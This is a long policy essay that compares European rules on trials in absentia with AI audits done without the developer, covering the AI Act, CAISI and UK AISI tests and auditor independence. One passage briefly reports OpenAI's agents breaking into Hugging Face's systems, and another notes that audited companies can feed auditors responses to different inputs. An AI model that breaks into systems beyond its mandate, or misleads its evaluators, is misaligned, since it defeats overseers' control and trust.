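# Recognising AI audits made without the developer: what European rules on trials in absentia suggest

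## Trials in a defendant's absence and AI audits in a developer's absence

A trial in absentia is a criminal trial at which the defendant does not appear in person. Some European countries forbid such trials, and others allow them with safeguards. Since 2009, European Union law has set out when one member state should enforce a judgment made in the defendant's absence by a court in another member state. The conditions concern notice of the trial, representation by a lawyer and the chance of a fresh hearing.

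Outside bodies also audit AI models without the companies that developed them. In an audit without participation, a government institute, university team or campaign group puts questions to a model, scores the answers and publishes the result, while the developer gives the auditor no access, information or reply beyond what any user gets. A regulator, safety institute or public buyer in another country (a receiving authority) may then have to decide whether to rely on the result. There is no settled rule for that decision, but European judges and legislators have spent some forty years on a comparable one and have recorded their reasons.

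### The right to be present at one's own trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, but its first paragraph does not expressly include a right to attend. That right comes from case law, and the leading early case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Colozza v. Italy* (1985).

Giacinto Colozza lived in Rome, where the police suspected him of fraud. In 1973 an investigating judge tried to notify him of the proceedings, but the bailiff went to an address Colozza had left years before. The judge declared him untraceable and appointed a lawyer for him. After that, court staff lodged his documents in the court's own registry, and the authorities later classed him as a fugitive. At the trial in 1976, three court-appointed lawyers in turn failed to appear, and a fourth, appointed during the final sitting, agreed with the prosecutor's submissions. The court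 sentenced Colozza to six years in prison, one more than the prosecutor had asked for. Meanwhile, other departments of the same prosecutor's office and of the Rome police had found his new address in connection with another case. Police arrested him at home in 1977. The Italian appeal courts never re-examined the merits, and he died in prison before the European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case.

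The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6. Defendants have the right to defend themselves, to question witnesses and to have an interpreter, and the Court found it "difficult to see how he could exercise these rights without being present". Any waiver of the right to attend had to be unequivocal, and a presumption based on failed searches did not meet that standard. But the Court did not condemn trials in absentia as such. It accepted the Italian government's point that a ban could paralyse criminal justice, since evidence disperses and time limits for prosecution run out. A state may therefore try a defendant in Colozza's position in his absence, provided that once he learns of the case he can obtain a fresh decision on the merits from a court that has heard him.

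In *Case of Sejdovic v. Italy* (2006), a larger bench of the European Court of Human Rights restated the position and gave two reasons why a defendant's attendance matters. The defendant has a right to a hearing, and the court needs to check what the defendant says against the accounts of the victim and the witnesses to reach an accurate judgment. The defendant may give up the right to a hearing, but accuracy is useful to everyone who later relies on the judgment, including a foreign court.

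### Mutual recognition and the European arrest warrant

Colozza was tried, arrested and imprisoned in the same country. When a convicted person now lives in another country, that country has to decide whether to enforce a judgment its own courts did not make.

EU states generally practise mutual recognition, which means giving effect to another jurisdiction's decision without re-examining its merits. A Spanish court that receives an Italian sentence, for example, does not reconsider whether the Italian judges believed the right witnesses. The best-known instrument is the European arrest warrant, which dates from 2002. A court or prosecutor in one state (the issuing authority) uses it to ask its counterpart in another (the executing authority) to surrender a person for trial or to serve a sentence. According to Ivičević Karas, in *Decisions Rendered in Absentia as a Ground to Refuse the Execution*,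 it was the first instrument to apply mutual recognition in criminal law, and judgments in absentia caused problems from its early years. Mutual recognition depends on states trusting one another's courts, but their laws on absent defendants differed widely.

Under the original law on the warrant, an executing authority could make the surrender of someone tried in their absence conditional on "an assurance deemed adequate" that the person would have an opportunity to apply for a retrial and to be present at the judgment. The executing authority decided what was adequate.

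Sejdovic's case shows how such a promise could fail, although it arose under the older law of extradition. A Rome court convicted Ismet Sejdovic of murder in his absence in 1996, and German police arrested him in Hamburg three years later. Italy's justice minister requested his extradition and added that Sejdovic would be entitled to seek leave to appeal out of time. When the Germans asked for more information, the Rome prosecutor's office replied that a new trial was "not granted automatically", because a court would first need proof that the authorities had wrongly deemed him a fugitive. Germany refused to extradite him. The European Court of Human Rights later took the same view of the Italian remedy, so the refusal looks sound. But Italy had no list to consult beforehand, and a different state might well have accepted its offer.

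That uncertainty was a main reason for reform. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2009/299/JHA* (2009) says that because the executing authority decided what was adequate, it was "difficult to know exactly when execution may be refused". Ivičević Karas adds that the old wording left states room to apply the standards of their own legal systems. Four related laws, on financial penalties, confiscation orders, prison sentences and probation, instead let the executing authority refuse outright. The European Parliament's *Judicial cooperation*, a summary of the reform, says these inconsistencies caused legal uncertainty and delays in carrying out judgments.

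Seven member states, including Germany, proposed a single set of grounds for refusal for all five laws. The Council of the European Union adopted it in February 2009, and member states had until March 2011 to bring it into national law, with an extension to the start of 2014 for those that declared serious difficulties. The Council left each state to run its trials, summonses and appeals as it wished, and specified only what an executing authority needs to know about a foreign trial before it loses the option of refusing.

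### The four conditions of Article 4a

For arrest warrants, the new rule is Article 4a. It begins with a power to refuse: an executing authority may decline a warrant for a prison sentence if the convicted person was absent from the trial. The power falls away if the warrant states that one of these conditions holds:

- The defendant knew in good time, from a summons or other official information, when and where the trial would take place, and knew that the court could decide without them.
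- The defendant knew of the trial and instructed a lawyer, who did in fact defend them at it.
- The defendant received the judgment, with express notice of the right to a fresh hearing, and either accepted the outcome or let the deadline pass.
- The defendant has not yet received the judgment, but will receive it promptly after surrender, with notice of the right to a fresh hearing and of the deadline for requesting one.

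Any one of these conditions is enough for surrender. A defendant who had proper notice of the trial and stayed away can be surrendered without having had a lawyer or the prospect of a retrial. A defendant who knew nothing of the trial can also be surrendered if a fresh hearing is available on return.

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this reading in 2013 in the case of Stefano Melloni, whom Italy had convicted in his absence and wanted Spain to surrender. Melloni had known of his trial, and two lawyers he had chosen had defended him. The judges held that the executing state could not also demand a retrial, even if its own constitution gave defendants more protection than EU law did. Ivičević Karas finds this open to dispute and cites another scholar, Cavallone, who reads the human rights case law as requiring both a lawyer and the possibility of a retrial.

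*Sejdovic* only partly supports that objection. In that judgment, the European Court of Human Rights required states to offer a fresh hearing to defendants who had neither waived their right to attend nor tried to escape trial, and Melloni, who had chosen two lawyers, is hard to place among them. The objection is stronger against the condition on notice. The Court also held that defendants do not lose their right to a lawyer merely by being absent, yet under Article 4a notice can be enough even when no lawyer attends the trial.

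### What an AI audit examines, and who carries one out

AI audits vary more than criminal trials do. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe third-party audits as a way to test and monitor AI systems, verify claims about them and check compliance with regulations. An auditor might ask whether a classifier treats two groups of people differently, or whether a chatbot lies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company as well, including its computing hardware, its security against theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

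Brundage and colleagues also reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information, so an audit without the developer's participation would not count. Other writers use "audit" more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists external auditors ranging from accredited firms and standards bodies to researchers, civil society groups and government organisations. The broader usage is more practical for a receiving authority, which has to deal with whatever audits it receives, and much of that work will be done from outside. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and call them valuable but insufficient.

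Governments produce some of the most detailed examples. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in fields including cybersecurity and mathematics. CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud hardware and found it about eight months behind the leading models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap closer to two months. CAISI mentions no contribution from DeepSeek beyond its published scores and recommended settings, though it does not rule one out.

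Three months later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release, before its developer, Moonshot AI, had made the files available for download. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary users cannot arrange and which presumably required the developers' help. It is unclear whether Moonshot helped.

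Campaigners and journalists work differently, since they mostly want to know what an ordinary user would see. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN's investigative unit tested whether chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme on children's safety online, the testers set up accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and tried ten platforms. They found that eight would regularly help, while one chatbot, Claude, refused most of the requests.

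Academic teams can often work without the developer too, particularly when a model's files are public. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four downloadable language models and needed nothing from the companies that made them. Universities also take part in evaluations that large institutions did not commission. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve projects on African languages, users or institutions. Ten of the projects tested models or benchmarks.

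### Why developers stay out

Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist giving auditors access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. The worry has some basis, since outsiders have used even ordinary paid access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities into another model.

Location is another obstacle. An American or British institute that wants to test a Chinese model has no obvious way to compel the company to attend, and the company may see little to gain from helping. Even domestic developers often have no duty to take part. Goyal and colleagues point to recent laws in New York City, California and the EU that require audits or related assessments, but the obligations are partial. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the incident did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules. In the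 only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI took part largely on its own terms, which shows that a developer's participation can be partial. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and the company could redact non-public information from their report.

Other developers are absent because nobody asked them to take part. The auditor may have overlooked this or kept the audit secret on purpose. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, for example, would undermine the test by telling the company. Goyal and colleagues also cite research showing that a company under audit can manipulate the evidence, for instance by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A criminal court has no comparable reason to hide a trial from the defendant.

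An absent developer may also keep considerable control over the audit. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Unlike a fugitive, who cannot stop the trial, a developer can stop an audit by closing the auditor's account, unless the auditor already has the model's files.

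### The question for a receiving authority

These reasons for absence would carry different weight in a European court. A company that declines a proper invitation looks like a defendant who has waived the right to attend, while a company that no one contacted is closer to the defendant in Colozza. An audit result cannot send anyone to prison, so a developer's claim to a hearing is weaker than a defendant's. The concern for accuracy depends much less on the stakes. CAISI, for example, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A developer taking part in the audit might have caught a setup error at once.

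There appears to be no mutual-recognition scheme for audits made without the developer's participation, and no earlier work that compares them with trials in absentia. A regulator that receives CAISI's findings on DeepSeek, or a campaign group's findings on ten chatbots, is in roughly the same position as executing authorities before 2009. It can decide for itself what is adequate, but has little guidance. Which conditions should lead a receiving authority to rely on such an audit, and should meeting one of them be enough, as it is under Article 4a?

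## What recognising an audit would do, and the routes that exist

An executing authority either agrees to a European arrest warrant or refuses it. A regulator that receives a foreign AI audit has more options, from filing the report with other material on the same model to banning a product. The developer's absence matters far more for a ban, so the regulator should decide what it wants to do with an audit before it examines how the auditor made it.

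### Five possible effects

An audit could have any of five effects, and EU law already has a power to match each. Most of these powers are in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The rest are in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on checking products, which also covers AI systems (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2024).

| Effect of the audit | A matching power in EU law | What the authority needs first |
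|---|---|---|
| Admit it as evidence | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(5) | Nothing: information in any format will do |
| Open an inquiry | AI Act, Article 75a(2) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Require the developer to answer | AI Act, Article 75a(3) | A stated legal basis and purpose, and a deadline |
| Impose a provisional measure | AI Act, Article 79(5) | Its own finding of a breach, and a company that has not put it right |
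| Treat the finding as settled | AI Act, Article 79(8) | Three months without an objection from another state or the European Commission |

The requirements become stricter down the table, as they should, because mistakes there do more harm. An authority that reads a poor audit can discard it with little harm to anyone. A mistaken ban can shut a developer out of the European market, and some of the damage will last even if the authority later lifts the ban. The weaker effects also give the developer a chance to respond, since an authority that refused to read any audit made in a developer's absence would never ask the developer about it.

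Even an inquiry does harm, because customers and investors react to the news, so developers could object to one. But the auditor has often published its results already, and an inquiry gives the developer a chance to correct them. An authority can also begin its inquiry in private.

The developer's absence is therefore no reason to exclude an audit from the file. To open an inquiry, an authority needs a report detailed enough for its own staff to judge whether the result is plausible. Before demanding an answer from the developer, it needs to know which version of the model the auditor tested and what went wrong, so that the developer has something specific to respond to. To impose a provisional measure, the authority should first have repeated at least the decisive tests itself, and it should hear the developer beforehand or very soon afterwards. Conditions as demanding as those of Article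 4a make sense only when an authority means to treat someone else's finding as settled, because only then is it in the position of a court asked to execute an arrest warrant.

Authorities need not move through these effects in order, and some can produce only some of them. A safety institute usually has no power to ban anything, but it can rerun the tests. A public buyer can ask a bidder to respond to the findings and, if the response is poor, choose another product, which affects the bidder almost as much as if the findings had been treated as settled.

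### National measures that bind other states

Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are the closest that AI law comes to mutual recognition. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country, must evaluate an AI system once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

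They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach concerns a practice that the act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*, and decides within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it approves the measure, every member state must act on it. Otherwise the first state must withdraw it.

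An audit made without the developer can start this procedure, since Article 79 does not restrict where an authority's "sufficient reason" may come from. Regulation 2019/1020 also requires authorities to consider complaints, media reports and other sources when they choose what to check. But the audit does not bind anyone in another country. The other states receive the first authority's own finding, which it made using legal powers that no outside auditor has. For example, CAISI's report on DeepSeek could prompt a French evaluation but could not replace one.

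The authority's own tests may still take place without the developer's knowledge. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex lets authorities obtain samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them. Using a cover identity is similar to posing as a 13-year-old to test a chatbot. Evidence that one authority has used can also go to another "without any further formal requirements". The process can continue even if the company doesn't respond. Once one authority has decided that a product is non-compliant, other states must presume that it is, unless another authority has investigated and reached the opposite conclusion, taking into account the company's input, "if any".

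Neither Article 79 nor Article 81 lists the grounds on which a state may object. A state might object because the developer took no part in the tests, and nobody can say in advance whether the Commission would accept that reason. Executing authorities faced similar uncertainty before 2009, when each decided for itself. The AI Act at least gives the dispute to a single body whose decision applies everywhere.

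The procedure also does not cover many of the best-known products. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI from 27 July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act, is the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company's chatbot built on its own model therefore appears to fall outside the national procedure in most cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the amendments postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, which leaves national authorities with fewer duties to enforce for now. The general rules in Regulation 2019/1020 may also change. ECOS's *Market surveillance and compliance of products* (2026), an environmental group's submission to a Commission consultation on revising the regulation, calls for an EU-level body with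 full powers where national gaps lead to non-compliance.

### Complaints, alerts and Commission evaluations

An outside auditor can complain to the AI Office about a developer's own chatbot. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* gives the text of the general right to complain, which belongs to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts supporting documents, so a campaign group could submit its tests of ten chatbots without having spoken to the companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can act on a complaint before it formally opens an investigation. It can order the company to provide access and explanations, and appoint outside auditors. A national authority that holds an audit made without the developer can ask the AI Office to take up the matter, and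 the Office must answer within four months.

The complaint form does not cover the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, on which other products are built. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), businesses that build on a model can complain about breaches of those duties. A university team that found a model unusually good at cyberattacks would have no such channel.

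An audit made without the developer might reach the AI Office through the scientific panel, which the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* describes as a body of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point at the developer, and it may include information that the panel gathered itself. The developer need not have taken part. An outside auditor cannot issue an alert, but Article 90 does not prevent the panel from relying on an outsider's work. An alert allows the AI Office to look into the matter but does not oblige it to.

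The European Commission's *Article 92* then lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts and fine a developer that refuses access. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour). It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

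A Commission evaluation under Article 92 is almost the reverse of an audit without participation. The developer has to let the experts in and may be unable to watch them. This addresses the fear that a company under test will adjust its answers. The Commission cannot adopt an existing outside audit as its evaluation under Article 92, but it can order an evaluation because of one.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, on a "prima facie finding" of a breach. These measures may even include keeping a model off the market. The regulation does not specify what evidence such a finding requires, so an outside audit might be enough. Keeping a model off the market because of a test the developer had never seen would be drastic, even with the right to be heard under Article 94. The Commission would do better to repeat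 the decisive tests first. This need not take long, as the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release.

### Accredited laboratories

Ordinary product testing has had a form of international recognition since 2000, when the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up its mutual recognition arrangement. National accreditation bodies assess one another and then accept each other's accreditations. A German buyer can therefore treat a test report from a laboratory accredited in Korea under the standard ISO/IEC 17025 like a German one. The arrangement commits only the accreditation bodies, so regulators still decide whether to accept the reports, unless their own law requires them to.

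None of this requires the manufacturer to take part. A laboratory tests the item its customer sends, and that customer may be a consumer group that bought the item in a shop. An audit made without the developer could therefore qualify if an accredited laboratory carried it out and the accreditation covered the test method.

That proviso probably excludes most AI audits today, because accreditation requires a method that other laboratories can repeat and assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. Researchers are interested in building something similar for AI. Faveri, Shank and colleagues' roadmap in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) includes certification and assurance as the layer that would connect different national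 rules. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker on evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions. They want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence.

EU law treats reports from accredited laboratories unevenly. Under Regulation 2019/1020, authorities must take "due account" of such a report when a company presents it to show that its product complies. If a consumer group commissions a report from the same laboratory and the product fails, authorities may use that report as evidence but have no equivalent duty to consider it.

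### American laws and the White House accord

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly assumed that the developer will open its doors to the auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's summary from October 2026, describes measures that three states enacted during the year:

- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.
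- California has one law to develop standards for auditing organisations and another to create a state register of AI auditors.
- Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

These measures offer no route for an audit made without the developer, and California's register could make such work harder. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. If the statute defines an audit as broadly as researchers do, an unregistered university team could break the law by testing a chatbot and publishing the results.

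At the federal level, the United States has several proposals and one voluntary agreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) finds a wide range of designs among recent American proposals, including private bodies that certify models, a government body that approves them before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies. Most of these designs would need the developer to hand over a model or admit the assessors.

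The agreement is the White House's AI accord of September 2026, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord does not help an authority that holds a report from an outsider the company did not invite. It also does not cover DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which did not sign.

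### Protection for outside evaluators

All these routes assume that somebody has been willing to carry out an audit. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage this. The terms are meant to stop misuse, but they also apply to researchers who provoke a model into misbehaving to study it. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they work in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities vouch for them. Some companies already had access programmes for researchers, but the companies chose who could join.

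*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group again led by Longpre, addresses how results are handled. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies with legal protection for those who use them, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others. Software security has had comparable arrangements for decades. The standard form would be particularly useful to a receiving authority. If a report identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw, the authority can check the claim without having to trust the person who made it.

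The results so far are modest. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over their services. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that other companies can choose to adopt. Adan and colleagues still list lost access and legal threats among the risks of testing models in 2026.

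The EU has gone only a little further. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Its preamble allows for legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law already provides a defence. Evaluators who use the Commission's complaint form must give their names and contact details. The anonymous channel is for people with a professional connection to the company.

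### The objection that companies cannot go to prison

A criminal judgment can take away a person's liberty, whereas an AI company risks lost sales or a fine. EU legislators made a similar distinction in Directive (EU) 2016/343, which sets minimum rules on the right to attend one's trial and protects only natural persons. In the preamble, they called it premature to legislate at EU level on the presumption of innocence for companies.

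This is largely correct as an argument about rights. But the 2009 reform also put its conditions into the EU law on financial penalties, which states use to enforce fines against companies as well as individuals. The legislators evidently thought the conditions useful even when nobody would go to prison. EU administrative law also gives companies procedural rights. The Commission's implementing regulation on AI evaluations refers to the Charter of Fundamental Rights when it grants developers access to the file, and it gives them at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

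Accuracy still matters, but the lower stakes limit how much procedure is worthwhile. A court may have to wait months for a lawyer to prepare, and few chatbot audits would justify the same delay.

### Civil default judgments as an alternative model

Civil courts routinely deal with absent companies. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give judgment by default, and other EU states normally enforce it under the Brussels I Recast Regulation, which has applied since January 2015. Under Article 45(1)(b), a defendant can have recognition refused if it did not receive the claim in time, and in a suitable way, to arrange its defence. It loses this protection if it could have challenged the judgment in the country that gave it and failed to do so.

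This suits AI developers better than Article 4a in some respects. The absent party has to raise the defect itself, which is reasonable for a company with a legal department. It also cannot ignore an available remedy and then complain abroad.

The civil model has much weaker evidence requirements. In some countries a court can give judgment by default without examining whether the claim is true, because it treats the defendant's silence as an admission. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *Trade Agency* (2012). An English court had given judgment against a Latvian company without assessing the merits or stating reasons. The EU court held that other states could refuse such a judgment only if, in all the circumstances, it was a manifest and disproportionate breach of the right to a fair trial.

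Two businesses in dispute over an invoice can accept that, since they bear most of the consequences, but many other people rely on an AI audit. If a developer ignores an auditor's letter, a school cannot tell from its silence whether the chatbot is safe for pupils. A criminal court that tries an absent defendant should still convict only on evidence, and an auditor should likewise have to base its findings on evidence. The civil rule is the better guide to who must complain about poor notice and what happens if they never do.

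### Who is harmed by a wrong finding

The criminal and civil rules both protect the absent party from findings against it. An acquittal needs no arrest warrant to enforce it, but it does have effects abroad. Once one state in the Schengen area has finally acquitted a person, the others may not prosecute them for the same acts, whether or not they attended the trial. Criminal law allows some guilty people to go free because convicting an innocent person is considered worse.

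A regulator of AI has no such reason to prefer mistakes in the developer's favour. If an auditor wrongly reports that a chatbot helps people plan violence, the developer loses business and has good reason to protest. If the auditor wrongly reports that the chatbot refuses, the potential victims bear the risk, and they cannot know that there is anything to protest. The developer may know from its own tests that the auditor missed something, but it has little incentive to say so.

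The same result can be adverse for one purpose and favourable for another. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the leading models is adverse if a public buyer wants the most capable system, but it would reassure an official worried about cyberattacks. A protest from DeepSeek would also help the official, because the company would want to show that its model could do more. A developer whose model had passed a safety test by mistake would have no such motive to challenge the result.

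Existing rules do little about this danger, and the duty to take account of accredited reports that companies themselves present may add to it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

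A receiving authority should therefore classify a finding by how it intends to use it. Notice, representation and the chance of a retest protect the developer, so they matter most for adverse findings. If a finding is favourable, the authority should ask how hard the auditor looked for problems. It should also not treat the finding as settled, because no absent party is likely to ask for the case to be reopened.

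## Whether the auditor can be trusted across borders

The four conditions in Article 4a all concern the defendant. They do not cover the judges' independence, because an executing authority must normally presume it. A regulator has no such reason to presume that an AI auditor was independent, so it should examine the auditor before it considers why the developer was absent.

### What European trust rests on

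In *Minister for Justice and Equality (Deficiencies in the System of Justice)* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained that the presumption rests on all member states' commitment to the same values and fundamental rights. Each state must treat the others as complying with them and, except in unusual cases, may not check whether another state respected those rights in a particular trial.

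This trust also depends on the factual assumption that criminal courts throughout the EU are independent and impartial. External independence means that a court takes orders from nobody and that its judges have adequate pay and protection against dismissal. Internal independence means that the judges keep an equal distance from the parties and have no interest in the outcome beyond applying the law.

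The third support is a common court, the CJEU. A national judge who is unsure what the rules on arrest warrants require can ask it for an interpretation, which all member states must follow. Defendants can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, as Colozza and Sejdovic did.

### Rebutting the presumption

The 2018 case began when Irish police arrested a man known as LM on three Polish warrants for offences including drug trafficking. LM argued that recent Polish laws had undermined the courts so badly that he would not get a fair trial. The Irish High Court shared his concern, partly because Poland's justice minister had also become the chief prosecutor and had a disciplinary role over court presidents. The High Court asked the CJEU whether it still had to examine LM's own prospects of a fair trial when the whole system was at fault.

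The CJEU held that it did, and required two steps:

1. The executing authority assesses whether general defects in the issuing state's courts create a real risk of an unfair trial. It must use material that is objective, reliable, specific and up to date.
2. It then examines whether those defects affect the courts that would try this person, and whether the person's situation, the alleged offence and the background to the warrant put them at risk. It must ask the issuing authority for any further information it needs, and refuse surrender if the reply does not remove the concern.

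An executing authority can skip the second step only if the EU's political institutions have formally suspended the arrest warrant system for the issuing state. In 2020, Dutch judges asked the CJEU whether the further decline of the Polish courts had made the second step unnecessary, and it said no. *The Human Rights Exception and the Fail Trial Exception* (2025) describes the case law as a move from blind trust to "real trust". Even so, a person who proves that a country's courts have lost their independence can still be surrendered to them.

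The CJEU has been stricter about who may issue a warrant. According to the campaign group Fair Trials, since a 2019 ruling prosecutors can issue European arrest warrants only if they can show that they are protected from the justice ministry's influence. Nobody has to prove that a minister interfered in the particular case.

### Possible substitutes for AI audits

AI auditors have no common set of legal duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) analysed 136 provisions from places such as the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and the EU. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, while some allow both. Most of the independent checks come from rules on financial supervision and data protection. The Emirates' central bank, for instance, wants outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks'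 AI suppliers every year. A regulator therefore cannot infer much about an auditor from the country where the auditor works.

AI auditors also lack the tenure and fixed salaries that protect judges' independence. Each auditor has to show through its ownership, funding and contracts that it is independent, and the receiving authority has to assess that evidence for itself.

If a Korean institute and a French regulator disagree about an audit, there is also no common court or other body that can decide between them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one organisation accredit and fund evaluators. Either body would help, but a European regulator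 would not have to follow an American body's decisions unless European law required it. For now, the nearest working equivalent is laboratory accreditation through ILAC, which covers few AI audits.

### AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators

The best candidate for a common standard is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, which published it in December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum, calls AEF-1 a "standard and checklist" in *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founding members of the forum, including METR, which evaluates advanced models, and the research institute RAND. It also reports that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's main provisions.

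As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets four kinds of condition:

- The evaluator has enough access to the model. The minimum is freedom to ask it open-ended questions, and the ideal includes its internal workings.
- The evaluator has the resources for thorough work, meaning time and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- The evaluator has analytic autonomy, so it decides on the scope and methods and on how to present the results.
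- The evaluator is transparent about its methods.

An auditor working without the developer could meet all four. A campaign group with ordinary accounts can ask a chatbot almost anything unless the company closes the accounts, and no agreement limits what the group publishes. But AEF-1 was evidently designed for evaluators who already have adequate access, so it is little help in deciding whether a developer should have granted more.

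Few audits would comply fully with AEF-1. Adan and colleagues compared it with eight projects that involved African evaluators, and none had documented all its conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. A regulator that insisted on full compliance would reject most university evaluations, including some sound ones.

AEF-1 may also be too lenient about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor owns them, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

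Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), published a few days earlier, traces the ties between the forum's members and the industry. The chief executive of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties do not prove bias, and people who can test advanced models have often learned to do so at the companies that build them. The gaps in AEF-1 are more worrying because a regulator could take a completed checklist as proof that no conflict exists.

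The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed a simpler test for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. A regulator could apply the same test to any auditor and check most of it from public records.

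### What the network of AI institutes has agreed

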